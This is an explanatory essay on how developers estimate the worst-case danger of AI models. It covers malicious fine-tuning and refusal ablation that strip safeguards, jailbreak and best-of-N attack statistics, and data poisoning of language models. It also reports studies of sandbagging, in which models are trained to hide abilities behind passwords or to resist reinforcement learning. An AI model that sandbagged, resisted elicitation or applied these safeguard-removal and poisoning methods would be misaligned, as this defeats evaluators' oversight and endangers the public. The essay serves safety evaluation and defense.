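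Removing refusals and allowing browsing, which had helped in biology, were of little use in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity task in these tests. The trained model didn't try browsing in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weak general skills rather than a lack of security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, failed to use hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. It had already had extensive training in these general skills before the experiment, and a few hundred more puzzles did not fix the problem.

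Other methods did no better. The team had gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and, separately, propose several next actions and choose the best. Neither method raised scores by more than four percentage points.

A real attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve for the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts:

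**pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).**

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If p is 20% and attempts are fully independent (α = 1), the model solves 89% of challenges within ten attempts. If it tends to repeat its mistakes, so that α is 0.5, it solves only 51%. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reaches 75% of the professional challenges after 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

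If gpt-oss did poorly at cybersecurity because of its limited general competence as an agent, a better agent would not have the same limit, with or without malicious fine-tuning. Closed models have since become much better at this work. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. The cybersecurity findings for gpt-oss should therefore not be applied to an open-weight model released today.

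### Which way the errors run

Wallace and colleagues list many reasons their estimates could be wrong. The direction of each error matters because the study supports two different claims, that fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High and that it adds little to what other open-weight models offer.

| Limitation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Small training sets that leave out some skills, such as exploiting unknown flaws in real software | Understates what gpt-oss can do |
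| Simple tools, with no teams of cooperating agents | Understates what gpt-oss can do |
| No further pretraining on hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out | Understates what gpt-oss can do, though perhaps not by much |
| Tests that mostly use harmless questions about single steps | Could go either way |
| Rival models not fine-tuned, and mostly without the same tools | Overstates the lead of gpt-oss |
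| Confidence intervals several points wide on some tests | Could go either way |
| No account of how easy each model is to run or how often it makes things up | Could go either way |

The harmless questions could overstate the danger, because a model that can do each step may still fail at the whole task. They could also understate it, since a model that fails them may still be able to help in another way. The gpt-oss models are probably more of a concern than their scores suggest because many people can run them. The larger version fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

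For the claim about High, the first three errors all bias the measurement in the same direction, and the true worst case is probably above the measured one. OpenAI's model card is slightly confusing here because it describes the biology tests as probing the model's "upper-bound capabilities" but later calls the cybersecurity results likely lower bounds. Both sets of results are likely lower bounds, since they come from a search and not a proof.

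The comparison with other open-weight models is more robust. Suppose the tests understate the worst case for gpt-oss by s₁ points and the worst case for a rival by s₂ points. Then

**measured lead = true lead − s₁ + s₂.**

If gpt-oss has a measured lead of 4 points over a rival, but the tests understate its ability by 5 points (s₁) and the rival's by 8 (s₂), its true lead is only 1 point. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to favor gpt-oss, which would make s₂ larger than s₁ and the measured lead too big. That is plausible because only gpt-oss was fine-tuned, but nobody measured s₂. If the rival was already close to its limit and s₂ was only 2, the true lead would be 7 points.

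A small lead over rival models also doesn't make a model safe in absolute terms. The researchers warn that many small steps could add up to a dangerous one.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method before release. One of them, the AI evaluation organization METR (2025), made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. METR considers five of those six implemented. For instance, OpenAI added training data on laboratory procedures and reported refusals separately from failures of ability. It declined a proposal from reviewers to use a more elaborate agent set-up in every test because it expected little gain.

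OpenAI only partly followed one of METR's urgent recommendations, which was to define High with clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning for them. Readers can see that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how close either model came to the High threshold. METR's review suggests that o3 was not far off. OpenAI had earlier found that o3 scored above expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so even a modest underestimate on that test could matter a great deal.

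The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave the company approval over the published account. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights, which someone with no budget could download. A limit on one attacker's resources does not cover this case, because the start-up has already done the expensive training.

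### Inkling and other releases of 2026

In July 2026 Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Inkling-Small with 276 billion. The company's safety assessment combined internal tests, work by four outside organizations, and what it calls a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. For that study, it trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It reports that these versions gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk that such models already pose.

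The conclusion is believable because other open-weight models beat Inkling on many general benchmarks in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling scored 63.8%. A model that trails its rivals in general ability is unlikely to lead them by much in dangerous abilities.

Thinking Machines' study appears to be a much weaker worst-case test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but doesn't mention training them to become better at biology or hacking. Removing refusals could hardly raise a model's score on test questions it was already willing to answer, so a result of "no new uplift" was likely regardless of what a more ambitious attacker might achieve.

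The company also published much less. The Inkling card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) each cover the altered versions in part of one sentence. The company doesn't report the altered models' scores, how it trained them, the attacker's budget, or which models it compared them with, so readers can't judge how hard it searched.

Meta did no malicious fine-tuning when it assessed its open-weight coding model, which has 32 billion parameters. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) explains that the company assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This reasoning is hard to defend, given how little skill it takes to remove refusals or to download a copy without them. Meta acknowledges that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning, and says it intends to do this in future.

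On Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking challenges, Meta's model solved 10 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described a strategy in general terms without carrying it out, and suspected this was a "soft refusal". If so, the score understates what gpt-oss could do after fine-tuning. OpenAI found that gpt-oss never refused cybersecurity tasks, but a count of outright refusals could miss such answers. OpenAI's result probably still holds, because the version with anti-refusal training did not do much better.

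| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Thinking Machines | Meta |
| Trained the model to stop refusing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained it for harmful ability | Yes | None described | No |
| Described the assumed attacker | Skilled, with a seven-figure computing budget | No | Not an expert in language models |
| Published scores after fine-tuning | Yes | No | Not applicable |

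Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals tells a developer little if the model rarely refuses. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 27, 2026. According to the news site Forkast, the model had helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback" in an evaluation. Ordinary cybersecurity tests of such a model already come close to showing what it would do without safeguards, so only training it for added ability could reveal much more.

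### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

Few developers can match OpenAI's study, but a much cheaper test is available to anyone who only wants to know what lies behind a model's refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, present software from FAR.AI that removes a model's safeguards and measures the difference. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

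**E = a · c,**

where a is its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after the safeguards are removed minus E before.

The accuracy a comes from WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The software takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would otherwise refuse, so refusals don't affect a. The compliance rate c comes from a separate set of openly dangerous requests.

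The accompanying paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), applies the test to Meta's Llama 3 models. The researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, and separately by refusal ablation, which suppresses a pattern in the model's internal activations that is linked to refusing. Multiplying the published accuracy and compliance rates for biology gives these values of E:

| Model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
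|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | No result |

Larger models were more dangerous without their safeguards, but this was barely visible in the released versions. The gap between the versions with and without safeguards grew less steadily with model size. With harmful fine-tuning, it was 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter model, because the larger model already complied with 18% of the dangerous requests as released.

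Refusal ablation gave a higher E than harmful fine-tuning for every model tested with both. It also left the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions nearly unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's quality score from 0.93 to 0.70 but did not change its WMDP accuracy.

E after ablation rose with model size, from 0.38 for the 1-billion model to 0.81 for the 70-billion model, but only part of this increase reflects greater knowledge. Accuracy grew by a factor of 1.46 (from 0.56 to 0.82) and compliance by a factor of 1.48 (from 0.67 to 0.99), so about half of the increase came from ablation removing refusals more completely in the larger model.

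The gap can widen because a developer has improved the safeguards. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the gap under ablation grew from 0.10 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version to 0.65 in the 72-billion-parameter version. Most of that growth came from the released models, whose E fell from 0.50 to 0.18 as they refused more. After ablation, E rose only from 0.60 to 0.82. For someone deciding whether to release weights, E after the safeguards are removed is the more useful number.

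Multiplying a and c also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on WMDP's harmless questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges that E will be too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous requests. E can also be above zero for a model that knows nothing. Guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right, so if the model complies with every request, its E is 0.25.

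The scale has little room left at the top, since the ablated 70-billion-parameter model already scored 0.81 out of 1 in biology. A model that could guide a novice through months of laboratory work might score hardly any higher, even though that takes far more than answering every multiple-choice question correctly. The toolkit also doesn't teach a model anything new. It can quickly show that a model's refusals conceal substantial knowledge, but a developer who wants to know how much ability an attacker could add still has to train the model for it, as OpenAI did.

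## How far below the true worst case might a search fall?

A developer whose search finds nothing alarming has only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. How far the true maximum might exceed that bound depends on how the developer searched, and we can estimate the gap statistically only for the simplest kind of search.

### What 40 failed attacks prove

If a team draws 40 attacks at random from a large pool and all 40 stay under its harm limit, it can be 95% confident only that at most 7.2% of the pool exceeds the limit. If 7.2% of the pool did exceed it, the chance that 40 independent draws would include none of those attacks is (1 − 0.072)⁴⁰, or about 5%.

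An attacker needs only one attack that works. If p were 7.2%, someone drawing from the same pool would have a 53% chance of finding one within 10 tries and a 95% chance within 40. The team would need about 3,000 failures in a row to lower the bound to 0.1%. Even then, the bound would cover only how common dangerous attacks are, and any of them could far exceed the limit.

A reported success rate of zero can hide this uncertainty. In one test in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, no attack succeeded. Estimating the margin of error by resampling the results gave a range of 0% to 0%, because there were no successes to resample, but the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate was 3.6%.

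The 7.2% figure also assumes independent draws, and most serious searches are guided. Hossain and colleagues usually ran 40 trials per attack, using earlier scores to choose later settings. A guided search usually finds high scores faster than random sampling, so its failure may well be stronger evidence. But it can also run most of its trials near one mediocre solution. No simple formula converts 40 guided failures into a percentage.

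Random draws have a different weakness. They provide little evidence about datasets that someone has deliberately optimized. The harmless examples that He and colleagues selected did several times as much damage as random ones, and a team testing only random sets of 100 would almost certainly never have drawn a similar set.

### When the search itself is at fault

Many searches for harmful alterations to a model's input have failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defenses for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attackers usually find a harmful alteration by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defenses made this gradient missing, random or useless, so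 the standard searches failed even though harmful alterations still existed. By approximating the missing gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

They also list signs that a search is malfunctioning, such as random guessing finding attacks that a gradient-based search misses, or an attacker failing despite being allowed to alter an image without limit. Similarly, a fine-tuning search that may train on openly harmful data for any length of time should be able to remove an ordinary model's refusals. If it can't, the team should suspect its own software first. Gradient-based searches for datasets need such checks too, since metagradients are often useless for ordinary training runs.

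The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to 12 recent defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although success rates had been near zero in most of the original tests.

A search can also stop too early. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard check of plotting an attack's success against the effort spent and confirming that doubling the effort doesn't help. The paper applies this check to harmful fine-tuning of models with built-in defenses, measuring harm at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, so a short attack did not reliably predict the harm from a longer one. If harm is still rising when a test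 ends, the developer knows that the lower bound is too low. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for that dataset and training method.

### Tests where researchers know the hidden ability

Researchers can measure how much a search misses by hiding an ability themselves and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and compared their new scores with the scores they got when given the password, which showed their real ability. The remaining gap was the amount the fine-tuning had missed. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters, and the main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code,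 and multiple-choice questions.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest to detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test unless given a password, and a second team had to identify which ones sandbagged. Both sandbagging models came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The second team first judged the models without training them and got only one of the five right. With fine-tuning, it got two right.

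| Study | Training data | Hidden ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Good solutions in programming or mathematics, often just one | Most |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | A few hundred correct multiple-choice answers | Most |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Good explanations of code errors | Well short of all, however many examples |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Solutions from a weaker model | Often far short of all, however many examples |
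| Taylor and colleagues | One correct solution to the tested task | All, in both models |
| Taylor and colleagues | One correct solution to a different task | Much in one model, almost none in the other |
| Taylor and colleagues | Helpful answers to harmful requests | None |

Fine-tuning was very effective when the researchers had good examples of the right task. The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Models trained on a weaker model's solutions did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below their own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of the human experts who wrote the examples.

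Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but it can reward only the successes that a model produces. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code errors. The results were much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was rarely right, so there was little to reward. A model might also resist training meant to reveal an ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that withstood reinforcement learning, although training them to imitate correct examples brought the ability back.

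Oak, one of the sandbagging models in the contest, hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges. Training on other tasks did not raise its score there. The team had 80 person-hours for this phase and ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, so it wrongly classed Oak as benign. Later analysis found that a single worked example would have raised Oak's score on the challenges by about 35 percentage points.

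Some developers test a model only by training away its refusals, and Thinking Machines described no other test for Inkling. The last row of the table shows that this training recovered nothing in the contest and lowered scores on most tasks. Other researchers have had more success with it, often using data closer to the test. It is a reasonable way to find abilities hidden by refusals, but abilities can be hidden in other ways.

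These results may make recovery look easier than it usually is. The researchers had added the hidden behavior by fine-tuning, and a few more examples could undo it. In a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models with the password built in from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Taylor and colleagues had too few models to estimate how often their methods would work. The experiments also concern abilities that a model already has, so they don't show how much new skill an attacker could add with better data, which was a large part of the uncertainty about gpt-oss.

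Still, a developer could use the method to test its own search. One group would hide an ability in a copy of the model, and a second group, without knowing what the ability was, would run the planned search on that copy. If the search missed the hidden ability, finding nothing in the real model would be only weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

### Testing with a stronger kind of attack

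Che and colleagues used fine-tuning as a deliberately harsher test of language models, to estimate what unknown prompt attacks could do. They tested 65 versions of the Llama model from their unlearning experiments, covering eight methods. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unseen prompt attack could achieve. It did not give an upper bound, because the attack did better on the other five models. All 65 models came from the same original model, so the pattern may not hold as well elsewhere.

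Milder tampering, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, better predicted which models an unseen prompt attack would affect most. Combining tampering results with prompt results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. When the prediction used four attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

A search that uses the wrong kind of attack can fall far short of the true worst case. After unlearning with representation rerouting, the model scored 26% on the multiple-choice biology test, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

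The same reasoning could help with fine-tuning itself. A dataset does damage by changing a model's weights, so the worst dataset can't do more damage than the worst possible change to the weights. To test how badly refusals could be lost, a developer could use refusal ablation, which worked better than harmful fine-tuning in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues. However, ablation adds no new knowledge to the model, and failing to find a damaging weight change doesn't prove that none exists.

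### Forecasting from smaller tests

The worst result found so far may not be the worst possible, so a tester can study how the worst result grows as the test gets larger. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, provides statistical methods for this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these methods to prompts.

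They started with p, the probability that a given prompt produces a particular harmful output. A prompt that looks safe in a few tries may have a p of one in a million. They could measure such small values because a language model assigns a probability to any given text, so there was no need to wait for the text to appear. They then converted each p into a score ψ and assumed that the highest score among n prompts grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

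**ψ = −ln(−ln p), and highest ψ among n prompts ≈ c + d · ln n.**

The method estimates the constants c and d from the ten highest scores in the test. If the worst of 100 prompts has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another third, so the forecast p is about 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for the worst of 100,000.

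Jones and colleagues tested whether 100 to 1,000 prompts could be used to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

| Forecasts of the worst prompt | Extreme-value method | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

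An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must have raised the average. A third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and their small and large tests drew prompts from the same source. They did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a similar forecast worked on 7,725 rephrased harmful requests, but that forecast extrapolated only a short way, using 30% of the requests to predict the rest.

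A related problem is to forecast how often an attack succeeds if the attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the success rate after N attempts per request from the rate after a smaller number n:

**success(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − success(n)) · (n/N)^α.**

The exponent α depends on how many requests are very hard to get answered. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In the paper's tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The tests also showed that the best attack with few attempts may not be the best with more. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

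The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried a variant of the model on a different attack, where some requests succeeded almost every time and many others hardly ever did. A single Beta curve couldn't fit both groups, and the model failed to reproduce even the measured results at 100 attempts. The paper therefore makes no forecast beyond 100 attempts, which seems right. Checking a model against existing measurements takes little work and should come before any extrapolation.

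### From prompts to datasets

The extreme-value calculation could in principle work for datasets. A team would draw many datasets from a pool, train a model on each, and extrapolate from the highest harm scores to the worst score expected among a much larger number of datasets. But the straight-line pattern that Jones and colleagues found for prompts might not hold for harm scores after training, and checking it would take a lot of computing because each dataset requires its own training run. With 40 runs, the ten highest scores would be a quarter of the sample, too large a share to represent the extreme end, and some would be high only because of measurement error.

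Forecasting the effect of a larger training budget from smaller ones is still an open problem, and Thinking Machines points to the work on rare behaviors as a useful example. The 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a curve fitted to early training could miss a later rise.

The bigger obstacle is that an attacker optimizes the dataset, and no extrapolation from randomly drawn datasets covers optimized ones.

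Forecasting is better suited to accidental damage than to deliberate attacks. A fine-tuning service trains on thousands of datasets that customers chose in good faith, and it can measure how much each one weakens the model's safeguards. If customers' habits stay fairly stable, the service could use its last 1,000 jobs to estimate the worst accident among the next 100,000. It would first have to remove any deliberate attacks from the sample, then update the forecast as customers and models changed.

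## How much damage can a few poisoned examples do?

Companies often gather fine-tuning data from contractors, users and public websites, and one of these sources may be an attacker. The attacker controls only part of the dataset, and the honest examples in the rest can limit what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied how strong this protection can be, mostly for simple classifiers. Experiments on language models seem at first to contradict some of their results.

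### The limit for any learner

Suppose a learner must sort items into two classes and wants to be wrong about at most a share ε of new items. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no method can guarantee this once the malicious share of the training data reaches

**ε / (1 + ε).**

For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart. In a simplified version, a spam filter has to learn whether a newsletter is spam, and 500 of its 10,000 clean training emails are copies of that newsletter. The attacker adds 500 more copies with the wrong label. Whether or not the newsletter is spam, the filter receives the same 10,500 emails, with 500 newsletters labeled "spam" and 500 labeled "not spam", and 4.8% of the emails are malicious. The filter has to make the same choice in both cases,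 so in one of them it will be wrong about 5% of clean mail. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, and neither does more computing power.

The filter could do better by flipping a coin for every newsletter, and would then misclassify about 2.5% of clean mail in both cases. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomizing can halve the error in general. If a share η of the examples is malicious, the best error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) with a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input, and half that with a randomized rule. The paper also shows that fixed rules are forced into the higher error only by inputs that recur often, like the newsletter. If the attacker can look through the clean data and choose which examples to replace, the limits rise to 2η for fixed rules and 1.5η for randomized ones.

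By this measure, a small amount of poison does little damage, since making 1% of the data malicious lowers the best learner's accuracy by about one percentage point. But ε is an average over clean inputs. A model that misbehaves on one input in a million has almost the same average error as one that never does, so these theorems offer almost no protection against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### A bound for a particular dataset

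These limits describe the best learner on the hardest task. For a developer's particular learner and dataset, the damage can be smaller or much larger than the share of poison. Steinhardt and colleagues computed their certificate for handwritten 1s and 7s with a method for measuring this damage in simple classifiers.

Their defender first discards outliers, which are examples too far from the center of their class, and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Let F be the set of all examples that the filter would let through, and let ρ be the number of poisoned examples per clean example. The classifier's loss on any example is at least zero, so its loss on the clean data can't exceed its loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training finds the parameters that make this combined loss as low as possible, so any other parameters θ would do no better. And for a fixed θ, the attacker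 can do no worse than to put all the poison at the single point in F where θ has its highest loss. After any attack, the loss on the clean data is therefore at most

**U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + ρ · (highest loss of θ on any example in F).**

Every θ gives a valid bound, and the defender looks for the θ that gives the lowest. If some θ has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example in F, then poison amounting to 30% of the clean data can't raise the loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Without the filter, the attacker might find an example with a loss of 50, and the bound would be 15.03, which is too high to be useful.

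The search for the lowest bound also produces an attack, made up of the worst admissible examples found along the way. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the combined loss under this attack approaches the bound as the search continues, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues could sometimes bring the two ends of the range close together. The bound is still only approximate for new data.

The table shows the highest error rates found. The number of poisoned examples was 30% of the number of clean examples for the two image datasets and 3% for the film reviews.

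| Dataset | Filter knows the true class centers | Filter estimates the centers from the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 4% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 4% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | 23%, up from 12% | Not tested |

For the dogs and fish, the certified limit with the ideal filter was 10%. The right-hand column is more realistic, because a defender rarely knows the true centers. In that case, the attacker's examples shift the estimated centers, so the filter admits examples it should reject. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets as safe with 5% poison or less.

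Even with the ideal filter, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate on the film reviews by 11 percentage points. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favorable, so an attacker has many ways to build harmful examples that look typical.

Suya and colleagues derived a similar bound and used it to explain why poisoning harms some datasets much more than others. They divided the distance between the two classes by the spread within each class, and separately by the size of the region where poisoned examples are allowed. Datasets with higher ratios should be more robust. The results below are for a linear classifier trained with 3% poison and no filter.

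| Dataset | Rise in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The pattern is clear, but Suya and colleagues call it a correlation, and they worked out the exact optimal attack only for one-dimensional data that follow two bell curves. Filtering outliers from the Enron emails considerably reduced the range of poisoned examples an attacker could use, but an attack still raised the error rate from 3.2% to 28.8%.

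None of these bounds carries over to fine-tuning a language model. The derivation assumes that training finds the lowest combined loss, but with a non-convex loss the attacker might steer training toward a worse solution. Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds would then be invalid.

### Which models can poison produce?

Poisoning attacks on neural networks have often been weak, but it isn't obvious whether this is because the attacks were poorly designed or because the networks are hard to poison. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), adding 3% poisoned data lowered a small image network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.1 percentage points. Changing the network's parameters directly, by a smaller overall amount, lowered it by about 25 points. Damaging parameters therefore existed close to the original ones,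 but training on the poisoned data did not reach them.

Lu and colleagues asked when poisoned data can make training end at a chosen set of parameters w. Training can stop at w only if the gradients there cancel:

**(average clean gradient) + ρ · (average poisoned gradient) = 0.**

If there is little poison, each poisoned example needs a large gradient to balance the clean data. In ordinary least-squares regression, an extreme example can have a gradient of any size, so an arbitrarily small share of poison can produce any w. In logistic regression, each example's pull toward w, measured as the dot product of w with the negative gradient, cannot exceed about 0.28. If the clean data pull away from w with a strength of 0.014, no poisoned data can produce w unless ρ is at least 0.014/0.28, or 5%.

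This is an impossibility result, and computing the threshold takes no training. But each threshold applies to only one set of parameters. To bound the damage, a defender would have to rule out every harmful set, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may not be feasible. The result also assumes that training runs until the gradient vanishes, so a model whose training stops earlier could still be harmful.

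### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly with reasonable confidence, then no defense can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can add and remove examples and knows what the clean data look like.

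With N = 10,000 and n = 100, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data. This is only accurate up to a constant factor, so the true number could be 30 or 300. Intuitively, at a rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 examples, just enough to learn from, would contain one poisoned example on average.

Suppose a learner must memorize the labels of 100 possible inputs. Each input has one of two labels, and knowing one input's label doesn't help predict another's. The learner needs on the order of 100 random examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input. Among 10,000 random examples, about 100 contain that input. If an attacker relabels half of those 100, the learner sees both labels equally often for that input and can only guess. Relabeling 50 examples means removing 50 and adding 50, so the attack size is 100.

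Wang and colleagues proved the scaling for three idealized tasks: this kind of memorization, matching already sorted groups to their names, and classifying data that follow bell curves of equal width. They also proved two broader results about telling one source of data from another. Let δ be the share of examples an attacker would have to change to make the first source look like the second. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the sources apart, and an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing about δN of N examples. With δ = 0.01 and N = 10,000, both numbers are again about 100.

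For classification in general, the rule remains a conjecture. The general theorems don't quite imply it because they give only a minimum for n. One example is deciding whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time. Here δ is 0.02, so the theorem requires on the order of 50 flips, but getting the answer right five times out of six takes about 2,500. With a million flips, N/n is 400, yet a majority vote would almost certainly still be right after an attacker changed 5,000 of them, since the coin produces about 10,000 more heads (or tails) than an even split. The mismatch is larger for a coin closer to fair. The conjecture can therefore hold only if its constant varies with the task or if it excludes noisy tasks like this one.

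Suya and colleagues also warn that the rule can be too pessimistic about attackers who can only add examples and who want to raise the overall error rate. They point out that n is usually unknown. If the conjecture holds for a task, partition voting, a certified defense, would be within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

### A few hundred documents

Under the conjecture, a defender with ten times as much data could tolerate ten times as much poison. Experiments with language models have found no such benefit from extra clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more text and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. They also varied the amount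 of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

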